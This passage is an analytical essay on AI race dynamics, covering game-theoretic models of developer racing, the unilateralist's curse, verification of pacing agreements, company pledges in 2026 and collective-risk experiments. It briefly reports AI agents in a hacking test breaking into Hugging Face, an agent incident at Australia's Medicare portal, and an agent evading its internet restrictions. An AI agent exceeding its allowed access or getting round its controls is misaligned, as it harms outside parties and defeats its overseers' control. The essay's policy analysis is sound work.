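
#### The unilateralist's curse

Even when every actor wants to serve the common good, one may act when it would be better not to. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty technologically advanced nations, each able to cool the planet and concerned only for the common good. Nineteen conclude that cooling it would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead. Because any nation can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic of the twenty judgements,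 which is likely to be too optimistic.

In their model, an action has some true value to the world, which nobody knows. Each agent's estimate equals that value plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative, and the agent acts if its estimate is positive. Suppose the action is harmful, and let p be the chance that any one agent wrongly thinks it beneficial. The chance that all N agents hold back is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

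If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16 per cent. The chance that somebody acts is about 50 per cent with four agents, 82 per cent with ten and 97 per cent with twenty. It rises because more agents could be wrong, not because any of them has become more reckless.

The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any one of five agents can block an action whose true value is +1, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will block it by mistake. Bostrom and colleagues mention the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, although they accept that some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest error.

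"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" recommends that when each member of a group can act or block action alone, members should be less willing to do so on their own judgement. They can share their evidence before anyone acts. If they can't, each can ask what it would believe if it knew it was the most optimistic of the group. In one version of the model, the best rule is to act only on estimates of the action's value above 0.54 in a group of two, and above 1 in a group of four.

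The curse depends on the errors being independent. Governments that read the same scientific reports will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors were identical, the chance of a wrong action would stay at 16 per cent however many governments there were. An online critique, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, adds that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. A rule that discourages people from acting alone also discourages some who are right when everyone else is wrong. The principle is most persuasive where a mistake would be permanent. In 1859, for example, the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two wild rabbits into Australia, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

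A developer deciding whether to release a powerful AI system could be in any of three positions. It may know the danger and accept it to gain an advantage, in which case only enforcement is likely to stop it. It may be willing to accept more risk than other people are, which raises the question of who should have a vote on the release. Or it may have misjudged the danger, in which case other developers' test results could change its mind. The race to build advanced AI involves the first problem most directly, but an agreement that dealt only with racing would not solve the other two.

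### Where six kinds of protection fit

The table applies these distinctions to six tasks. In one of them, DNA-synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check their customers and refuse requests for dangerous sequences.

| Task | Closest type | Reason | How certain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid defence | Best shot | One successful deflection protects everyone | Clear for deflection; the search for asteroids is closer to summation, since each telescope adds coverage |
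| Disease surveillance | Weakest link | An outbreak can start in the country that watches least | Doubtful: other countries may still detect it in travellers, but later |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Weakest link | A customer refused by careful suppliers can try a careless one | Doubtful: each supplier that screens still makes the search harder |
| AI safety research | Best shot | One team's discovery could serve every developer | Doubtful: much progress is cumulative, and a discovery protects nobody until developers use it |
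| Frontier AI restraint | Mutual restraint | One developer that goes ahead could endanger everyone | Doubtful: it depends on whether a single system could cause worldwide harm |
| Incident reporting | Summation | Each report adds to what others can learn | Doubtful: the one incident that somebody conceals may be the most important |

Many real cases fall between the pure types. Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's rules as the extremes of a range that also includes "weaker-link" goods, for which raising the smallest contribution helps most but raising larger ones also helps. A simple way to model such a good is to take the geometric mean of the contributions. For the three states at 9, 5 and 1, protection is the cube root of 45, or about 3.6. Another unit adds 0.9 if the weakest state supplies it, 0.2 if the middle one does and 0.1 if the leader does. DNA-synthesis screening is probably closer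 to this than to a strict weakest-link good, so the least careful supplier deserves the most attention, but the other suppliers' efforts still help.

A single danger may also need several kinds of cooperation. Barrett's table classes preventing new diseases as a weakest-link good, but suppressing an outbreak at its source as a good that a single best effort can supply. A capable country can send a team to contain an outbreak abroad, provided that it knows about the outbreak. When SARS appeared, the Chinese authorities kept it secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. China had no legal duty to report it, because international rules then required states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

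AI safety divides in a similar way. AI Impacts treated the technical problem of controlling a superhuman AI system as a task for a single best effort. It treated stopping governments from racing to build such a system, or from keeping its benefits for themselves, as a problem of mutual restraint. It considered a future in which governments lead AI development, but companies lead it now, so governments would have to restrain firms as well as themselves. If AI Impacts is right about the technical problem, a rich state or company could make an important discovery alone, but it could not make its rivals use it.

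### How well the label fits AI safety

Blomquist and colleagues published the fullest study of the label in March 2025. The sixteen researchers, several of them at Chinese institutions, apply the free-rider argument to companies as well as states, and see it as a reason for governments to coordinate and spend public money.

Blomquist and colleagues also conclude that AI safety includes all three of Hirshleifer's types. Common standards for assessing safety need a broad effort, partly because developers may otherwise move to countries with looser rules. Basic monitoring has to reach every place where people develop or deploy AI, since the danger could come from any of them. A breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended might need only one well-funded team.

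One proposal is to build up from national rules, as happened with nuclear power, aviation and food. For example, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to US reforms that later influenced international standards. This approach is sensible for faults that first appear on a small scale. It is much less reassuring for a danger whose first serious accident could be worldwide, because there would be no local failure to learn from. Its proponents acknowledge part of this difficulty when they say that adding safety measures after deployment will probably be far harder.

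Their definition of AI safety is very broad, ranging from biased algorithms and privacy breaches to threats to human agency and social stability. If a biased hiring system treats applicants in one country unfairly, that country's government can act alone, and people elsewhere gain little from the fix. The public-good argument is much stronger for accidents and misuse whose effects cross borders.

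The study acknowledges that the framing has weaknesses. Calling safety everyone's responsibility may weaken the pressure on the few companies and states that create most of the risk. Companies may spend less on safety research if they expect to have to give the results away. Developing countries may see safety requirements as obstacles to their growth, as many saw limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Some actors may present work as safety research when it mainly makes their systems more powerful.

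#### Keeping a safety method secret

Blomquist and colleagues accept that companies can restrict safety techniques through intellectual property, but they expect the knowledge to spread eventually because AI researchers have usually published their work openly. That habit can change when a method becomes commercially or militarily valuable.

How much secrecy matters depends on the type of good. If one country deflects an asteroid, people elsewhere are protected without knowing how its spacecraft works. But suppose that the contributions of 9, 5 and 1 come from three AI developers, any of which could cause a disaster. The leader's method makes its own systems safer, but the world remains exposed to the developer at 1. Sharing the method might raise that developer to 9 with little extra effort, so secrecy does the most damage where safety is a weakest-link good. The protection people would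 enjoy if every developer were careful is non-excludable, but developers can keep the methods needed to achieve it secret.

Sharing everything isn't a complete answer, because some safety work can also make AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They think developers can separate some safety work, such as testing procedures, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms, from work on capabilities. Other safety work is harder to separate, including research on making systems reliable and on using AI to supervise AI. For methods that could help a rival, they suggest using trusted intermediaries or disclosing only part of the work.

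A safety method can also change how much people use a system. If it halves the risk from each use but makes the system dependable enough that companies use it three times as often, the total risk rises by half. So even a method that its inventor gives away is a public good only if the additional use doesn't cancel the gain in safety, which has to be tested for each method.

### Who pays when AI systems cause harm

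In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI built the agents or ran the test, but it had to deal with the intrusion.

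OpenAI also bore some of the loss, since it later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. But a developer that considers only its own losses will still take too little care. Suppose an accident would cost the developer 20 and outsiders 80, and a precaution that costs 5 would lower the accident's probability by 10 percentage points. The precaution is worth 10 to everyone together but only 2 to the developer, so the developer has no financial reason to take it.

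OpenAI and Hugging Face are both headquartered in the United States, so a single government could in principle make OpenAI compensate Hugging Face. Another AI agent incident in 2026 involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia can strengthen its own systems, but it has no authority over how companies train and test AI in other countries, and the people who rely on Medicare have no vote there.

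Both incidents are evidence that AI accidents can harm outsiders. That is a much weaker claim than that one careless developer could endanger the whole world, and neither incident came close to a global catastrophe. The break-in differs from the unilateralist's curse because nobody at OpenAI had to decide that attacking Hugging Face was a good idea. But if each developer has a small independent chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident still grows with the number of developers, as it does in the curse. Asking developers to consult each other before they act would do little to prevent accidents that none of them intends.

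A useful incident-reporting system would have to take reports from victims as well as developers, including victims in countries that develop no frontier AI. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI says it found only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. A rule that required only developers to report incidents would have produced no report during those four days.

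## Is the race to build advanced AI a free-rider problem?

The race to build advanced AI is only partly a free-rider problem. A free rider gains by doing nothing. For example, a country that leaves others to deflect an asteroid saves money without making the asteroid more dangerous. A company or state that races to build advanced AI spends heavily for private gains, such as profits or military power, and creates a danger for everyone in the process. It may also take customers or security from its rivals, whereas a free rider takes nothing from the states that pay. Making every racer contribute to a common fund would pay for more safety research, but each would still have the same reason to hurry.

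The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the players expect the shared danger to be fairly small, though people often describe both the race and the free-rider problem that way.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose between caution and racing. If both are cautious, each gets 3. A developer that races alone gets 4, and its cautious rival gets 1. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 2. If either races, both also face a risk of catastrophe, which lowers each developer's payoff by an expected loss of x. This is the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the damage, so x is 2 whether there is a 1 per cent chance of losing 200 or a 20 per cent chance of losing 10.

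| One developer | Its rival | Payoff to the first | At x = 0.5 | At x = 2 | At x = 2, if a second racer doubles the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Cautious | 4 − x | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Cautious | Races | 1 − x | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Races | Races | 2 − x | 1.5 | 0 | −2 |

At x = 0.5, the developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whether its rival is cautious (3.5 against 3) or races (1.5 against 0.5). Both therefore race and get 1.5 each, although they would each get 3 if both were cautious.

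At x = 2, a developer does better by being cautious if its rival is cautious (3 rather than 2), but still does better by racing if its rival races (0 rather than −1). This is an assurance game, in which each developer wants to do what the other does. The incentives change at x = 1, where the expected loss equals the extra 1 that a lone racer gains.

The last column assumes that a second racer adds as much danger as the first. If its rival races, a developer then gets −1 by staying cautious and −2 by racing too, so caution is best whatever the rival does. At x = 2, caution is always best once the second racer adds more than half as much danger as the first.

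In the assurance game, how much a developer must trust its rival depends on x. Let p be the chance that the rival will be cautious. Compared with racing, caution gains x − 1 if the rival is cautious and loses 1 if the rival races. Caution is therefore the better bet when p(x − 1) is greater than 1 − p, which simplifies to p > 1/x. At x = 2, a developer has to think its rival more likely than not to be cautious, while at x = 10, any chance above 10 per cent is enough.

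Part of the disagreement over AI policy is therefore a disagreement over x. Someone who puts it at 0.5 will think promises of restraint are worthless without penalties, while someone who puts it at 2 may think good evidence of the rival's intentions would be enough. The developers may also disagree. If one believes x is 0.5, it will race whatever its rival does, and a rival who believes x is 2 will then race too, since racing gives it 0 and restraint gives it −1. The developer with the lower estimate determines the outcome for both, much as the most optimistic actor does in the unilateralist's curse.

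### How careful will a racer be?

Real developers can also choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of that choice, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and picks a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

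Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the reduction gains the team εse/μ. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then the reduction adds ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en).

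More competitors and more hostility both make the race more dangerous. With two teams, μ = 2 and the maximum enmity of 1, both teams choose complete safety. With five teams, the safety level s falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. Halving the enmity between the five cuts that chance to 20 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. A team that learns its rival is close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. On this reasoning, openness between AI companies could make disaster more likely.

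The result depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Research also involves luck, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) include in their model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. A number m measures how decisive a lead is. At m = 0 the winner is random, while a lead of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning at m = 1 and 95 per cent at m = 6. States are tempted to cut corners only if a small lead is likely to decide the winner, so risk usually rises with m. At low values of m, a race in which everyone's capabilities are public is safer than one in which each state knows only its own. In their main example, the race with private capabilities becomes the safer one above about m = 6.

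Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the dangers of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing intercontinental missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed he was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The launch of Sputnik had a similar effect for the opposite reason, because it showed everyone that the two countries were close. The researchers give one historical case for each combination of secrecy and closeness, which illustrates the theory but doesn't test it. Nobody knows how decisive a small lead in AI would be.

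The same paper also describes a true free-rider problem. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that only the winner's precautions matter, but a losing team can also cause an accident while testing its systems. In that case, each state's care partly protects a rival's victory, which the state values little, so it takes less care. In the model, if the winner's and loser's precautions matter equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level up to 45 per cent lower. A race that starts from the desire to win can therefore also involve free riding.

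#### Why drug companies don't race to the bottom

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) suggest that companies in other industries where speed is profitable, such as pharmaceuticals, most plausibly maintain safety because regulators, courts and customers penalize them for dangerous products. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a system is and many of the people it harms are not customers.

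Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, list five conditions that favour cooperation, each corresponding to a number in the two-developer game. Cooperation is more likely if developers trust each other (a high p), gain a lot from mutual caution (the 3), lose little when a rival cheats (1 − x), gain little by cheating (4 − x) and suffer badly when everyone races (2 − x). Changing one number can change another. For example, a law that makes cheating less profitable also gives each company more reason to trust the rest.

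Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They acknowledge that this may be wrong, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If a company racing alone gained nothing by being first, it would have little reason to race. They also treat cooperation as a yes-or-no choice, but a company can keep most of its safety promises and quietly weaken one, leaving its rivals unsure whether it has cheated.

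### Does a greater danger stop the race?

Several recent models have a turning point like the one at x = 1. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, the race to build AI that matches people across most mental tasks stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the harm from losing control of the AI exceeds the advantage of being first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is already a "trust dilemma", which has the structure of an assurance game. They say the reasons people give for racing also imply that the race is extremely dangerous.

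Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a difference in strength between two states. They assume that a state that races accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Both states race if they think a catastrophe would do little harm, and both pause if they think it would do great harm. In between, they may pause if they trust each other. But if one state is well ahead, it may pause while the weaker one races, because cutting corners is the weaker state's only chance of winning. That outcome never occurs in the simple game, where the players are equal. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a more reassuring conclusion about weaker states, which is that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology until it has caught up.

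Roussel and colleagues say there currently appears to be little room for a moratorium, but they expect more as people become more worried about losing control of AI. Their evidence includes open letters and opinion polls, which are a poor guide to the harm governments weigh when they decide. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

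#### When profit alone would slow two firms down

The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask whether companies that care only about profit would ever slow down by themselves. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the fastest possible development. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

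At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, the firms may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other. At high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing no longer is. When the firms are unequal, pacing means the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety and waits for safety or its rival to catch up, while the follower keeps racing.

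"High risk" here means an alarming level of risk. In the simplest case, the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Suppose that developing at full speed would raise both firms' profits by 8 per cent a year, and that safety advances half as fast as AI does. Fudenberg and Koh's equations then imply that the firms earn more by pacing together than by racing together only if racing carries a disaster risk of more than 4 per cent a year, or about one in three over a decade. The firms accept this much risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took other people's losses into account.

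#### The case that danger doesn't matter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He models a race that is already under way, in which the winner takes almost everything and a catastrophe ruins both sides equally. Under these assumptions, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision about when to deploy. A greater danger only increases the range of cases in which the players deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. He predicts that even serious accidents short of extinction would not slow them down.

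The two-developer game shows the same effect. A developer whose rival is certain to race does better by exactly 1 if it races too, whatever the value of x, because the loss is the same either way. Tan's conclusion therefore depends on the rival continuing regardless and on a second racer adding no danger. The second condition holds if the danger comes from reaching a certain level of capability, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, since only the leader's progress then matters. But it fails if each developer separately risks an accident, because two developers that each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe create a 19 per cent chance between them.

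*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on general AI. Few of them could compete at the frontier, so treating the race as a contest between two players may still be a fair approximation. But an agreement between two leaders might help only until others catch up.

### The argument for staying ahead

Many people who accept that AI is dangerous still think racing is safer than letting a rival lead. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, disputes this view but quotes a defender of it, who thinks the winner takes all and expects treaties to be almost impossible to enforce. Roussel and colleagues report a related argument from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. After public figures called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, Alibaba's chief executive announced a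 plan to develop it with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute argued that if America alone stopped, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

This is a strong objection to stopping alone. Even at x = 2, a cautious developer whose rival races gets −1 and would do better to race. The objection applies to stopping together only if the rival would secretly carry on.

The argument is harder to answer when a developer believes it is safer than its rivals. Suppose it expects a loss of 0.5 if it builds advanced AI first and 2 if its rival does, and thinks each has an even chance of winning if both race. Against a cautious rival, it gets 3.5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Against a rival that races, it gets 0.75 by racing and −1 by holding back. Racing has the higher payoff in either case, even though the developer considers its rival's AI very dangerous. If the rival holds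 the same belief about itself, both race, and at least one of them is wrong about who is safer.

A developer may be more careful than its rival, so this doesn't refute the case for staying ahead. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that racers sacrifice some safety for speed. A careful developer in a close race may then have to give up much of the care that justified staying ahead.

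### Penalties, trust and inspection

In a prisoner's dilemma, an institution has to change the payoffs. At x = 0.5, a fine of more than 1 for racing would make caution the better choice whatever the rival did. A fine between 0.5 and 1 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Sharing the prize would also work. If a lone racer had to give 1.5 to its cautious rival, each would end up with 2. A developer would then do better by being cautious, whether its rival was cautious (3 rather than 2) or raced (2 rather than 1.5). Tan favours both approaches, through legal liability for unsafe AI and advance agreements to share the winner's gains.

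Courts and governments can impose such rules on companies in their own country, but no authority can collect fines from states that break them. One alternative is a bargain that both sides want to keep. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes one in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

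Any institution that limits racing may also protect the companies already ahead. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention would mainly preserve the profits of established firms. Askell and colleagues distinguish agreements on safety from agreements not to compete. Competition law is meant to prevent companies from colluding at their customers' expense, and an agreement to slow down is closer to such collusion than an agreement to test products before release.

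In an assurance game, evidence that the rival is holding back matters more than fines, and people may need a lot of it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants, paired as competing developers, made unsafe choices partly because they feared falling behind. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain the results. Only the player who took a risk was exposed to its danger, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when the danger is shared.

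#### What inspectors would need to see

An agreement would first have to define racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms can see how far safety research has advanced and stay level with it, but no such measure exists for real AI systems. Negotiators could instead limit something easier to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model. That would be a rough substitute, because better methods can produce a more capable model from the same computing power.

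Inspectors would also need to know where large-scale training could take place. Such training currently uses many specialised chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide completely. But the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers, so inspectors could not tell from a list of buildings and chips whether anyone was breaking the agreement. They would need records of what the chips were doing, in a form that the company could not falsify and that did not reveal trade or military secrets.

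They would also have to see unreleased systems. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys its system. The longer it stays hidden, the greater the lead the firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain pacing.

A repeated version of the two-developer game shows why it matters how quickly cheating is detected. Suppose that x is 0.5, that the developers choose again every month, and that each month counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. If both hold back, each gets 3 a month. A cheat gets 3.5 a month until its rival notices, and then 1.5 a month once both are racing. Cheating is worthwhile only if it goes unnoticed for at least 14 months. Inspectors who reliably caught cheats within a year could therefore sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, unless a year's secret lead was enough to win outright,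 because there would then be no later months in which to punish the cheat.

Faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that cannot restart once they have stopped, and that suspect their rival may never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection means each firm loses less by waiting until the other has stopped, so both may carry on when they would otherwise have stopped at once. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. Tan expects verification to slow a race during development but to make the final stage, when one side might break out and deploy, less stable.

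Inspection could also show rivals that they are close, which has been found to make them take more risks. An inspectorate could reduce this problem by reporting only whether each side had kept to the limit, not how capable its systems were. The two sides would then have to trust the inspectors.

Much of this is missing. Roussel and colleagues list the lack of ways to verify AI agreements as one practical obstacle to a moratorium. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that reliable verification is still a long way off, since OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents. An outside inspector with less access would probably have taken longer.

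### What companies did in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh, who quote both men, infer that each firm would prefer to slow down if its rivals did the same.

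The remarks are weaker evidence than they appear. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a mutual pause, because its payoff would be 3 instead of 1.5. It differs from a company in an assurance game only in what it would do once its rivals had stopped, and no frontier developer has yet been in that position.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that pledge in February, and Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a company that expects its rivals to race is better off abandoning a pledge like the original one. The new condition also removes the promise when the race is close, which is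 when the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu predict the greatest temptation to cut corners.

"Pacing the Frontier," an open letter published in July, asked Washington to back international work on the tools that pacing would require. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. They were thus asking for help with the problem in an assurance game of how each side can know what the other is doing.

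Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed in September. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI, and Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support for pacing. Admitting evaluators is better evidence of a company's intentions than signing a statement, because a company that planned to cheat would have more to lose from it. Admitting them does not commit either company to slowing down, and its value will depend on whether the evaluators can see unreleased systems and tell outsiders what they find.

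OpenAI did stop some of its work alone. Besides the two-week pause that followed the Hugging Face break-in, it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as OpenAI (2026) describes in *Path to Astra*. After an agent evaded its internet restrictions on 20 September, it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. A lone pause looks irrational in the prisoner's dilemma, but OpenAI was responding to failures that had already damaged it, so a short stop to repair its controls may have been worthwhile whatever its rivals did. Such a stop is also consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leader can wait for a time. Holding back for a year while a competitor overtook it would be much harder, and these pauses don't show whether OpenAI would do so.

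Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. His position makes sense if each company's own losses are enough to make it careful, but much less sense if most of the damage would fall on outsiders, whom a company has little financial reason to protect.

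President Donald Trump vowed the same month never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*). His government had just agreed to open a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, which could build trust, but his refusal to slow AI down makes legal penalties for racing unlikely while he is in office. American companies that want to limit their pace would therefore have to rely on voluntary inspection and each other's promises. That might be enough at x = 2, but at x = 0.5 each company would still gain by breaking its promise if it could do so unnoticed for long enough.

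## What do people do in experiments on shared catastrophe?

In laboratory experiments on shared catastrophe, players risk real money, and all of them stand to lose it if the group contributes too little. Most groups avert the disaster if the loss would be large, the players can tell each other their plans, and they know exactly how much the group must contribute. Most groups fail when they don't know how much is enough.

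### The collective-risk game

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game that many later studies have adapted. Students played in groups of six, and each received €40. In each of ten rounds, every player anonymously put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account. If the account reached €120, players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the researchers spent the €120 on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing everything they had left, depending on the group. They knew the chance from the start.

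A fair share of the target is €20, which leaves each player with €20. If nobody contributes, each player has €40 and takes the gamble.

| Chance of loss | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 90 per cent are troubling because reaching the target would have left these players five times better off on average. At 10 per cent, the players were right not to give up half their money to avoid a one-in-ten chance of losing it all. Their choice doesn't show that people are indifferent to a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Protection would have been worth buying at any risk above 5 per cent if it had cost €2 each instead of €20.

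Ten groups is a small sample, so five successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 19 and 81 per cent.

*Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an earlier experiment that tested what makes people give to such an account when they get no money back. Students gave more after reading a summary of climate research by the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. They also gave substantially more when other players could see who had given.

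### When nobody knows how much is enough

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), groups still cooperated when they were unsure how much they would lose in a catastrophe, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure how much they had to contribute to prevent it.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the pair's 2014 follow-up, and the numbers in that experiment help to explain the difference. Ten players could each contribute up to ten poker chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each player €0.05, whoever had paid for it. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

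Suppose each player contributes ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, so that the group just reaches 150. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, after allowing for the lost return, but causes a loss of €15. Even holding back all 15 chips saves only €5.25. Nobody gains by free riding as long as the others contribute, so this is an assurance game. Uncertainty about the size of the loss hardly changes this. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, even a player who expected it to be €10 would do better to contribute.

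The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Holding back one expensive chip then raises the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point. The player saves €1 and loses €0.20 on average, €0.15 from the added risk and €0.05 from the lost return. Yet contributing the chip would have been worth €0.20 to each of the ten players, or €2 in total, twice its price.

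A narrower range makes each chip more likely to be decisive. If the range is w chips wide, an expensive chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 to the player who buys it, which is more than its €1 price only if w is below about 16. The results fit this calculation well.

| Possible thresholds | Value of an expensive chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it completes the target | 80% |
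| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

These groups played only once, but governments negotiate for decades, and the science may improve in that time. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore tested warnings that arrived partway through a ten-round game. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia, put them in groups of six and gave each player $40. Players lost 90 per cent of their remaining money if their group missed the threshold.

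When groups knew that the threshold was $120, nine out of ten reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, three out of ten contributed that much. Other groups received a warning after the fifth round that narrowed the range. Four out of ten contributed $120 when the new range was $84 to $156, and seven out of ten did when it was $108 to $132. Contributions clearly rose after the more precise warning, but the difference between seven groups out of ten and the three out of ten without a warning was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups that received the more precise warning contributed the $132, or $22 per member, that would have guaranteed their safety.

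Uncertainty about the threshold also makes promises less reliable. Hurlstone and colleagues note that when players know the threshold, their proposals for the group, their pledges and their payments match closely. When they don't, they tend to pledge less than their proposals would require and then pay less than they pledged. People still contribute more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

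### Pledges and unequal wealth

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011), 240 students at the University of Magdeburg played a version of the six-person game with a 50 per cent chance of loss. A computer made everyone's choices in the first three rounds. In equal groups, it contributed €2 a round for each player. In unequal groups, it contributed €4 a round for three players and nothing for the other three, which left the "poor" players with €28 and the "rich" ones with €40. Every group therefore began round 4 with €36 in the account and needed €84 more. Half the groups could also make non-binding pledges about their future contributions, once before round 4 and again after round 7.

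| Starting position | Reached the target without pledges | Reached it with pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
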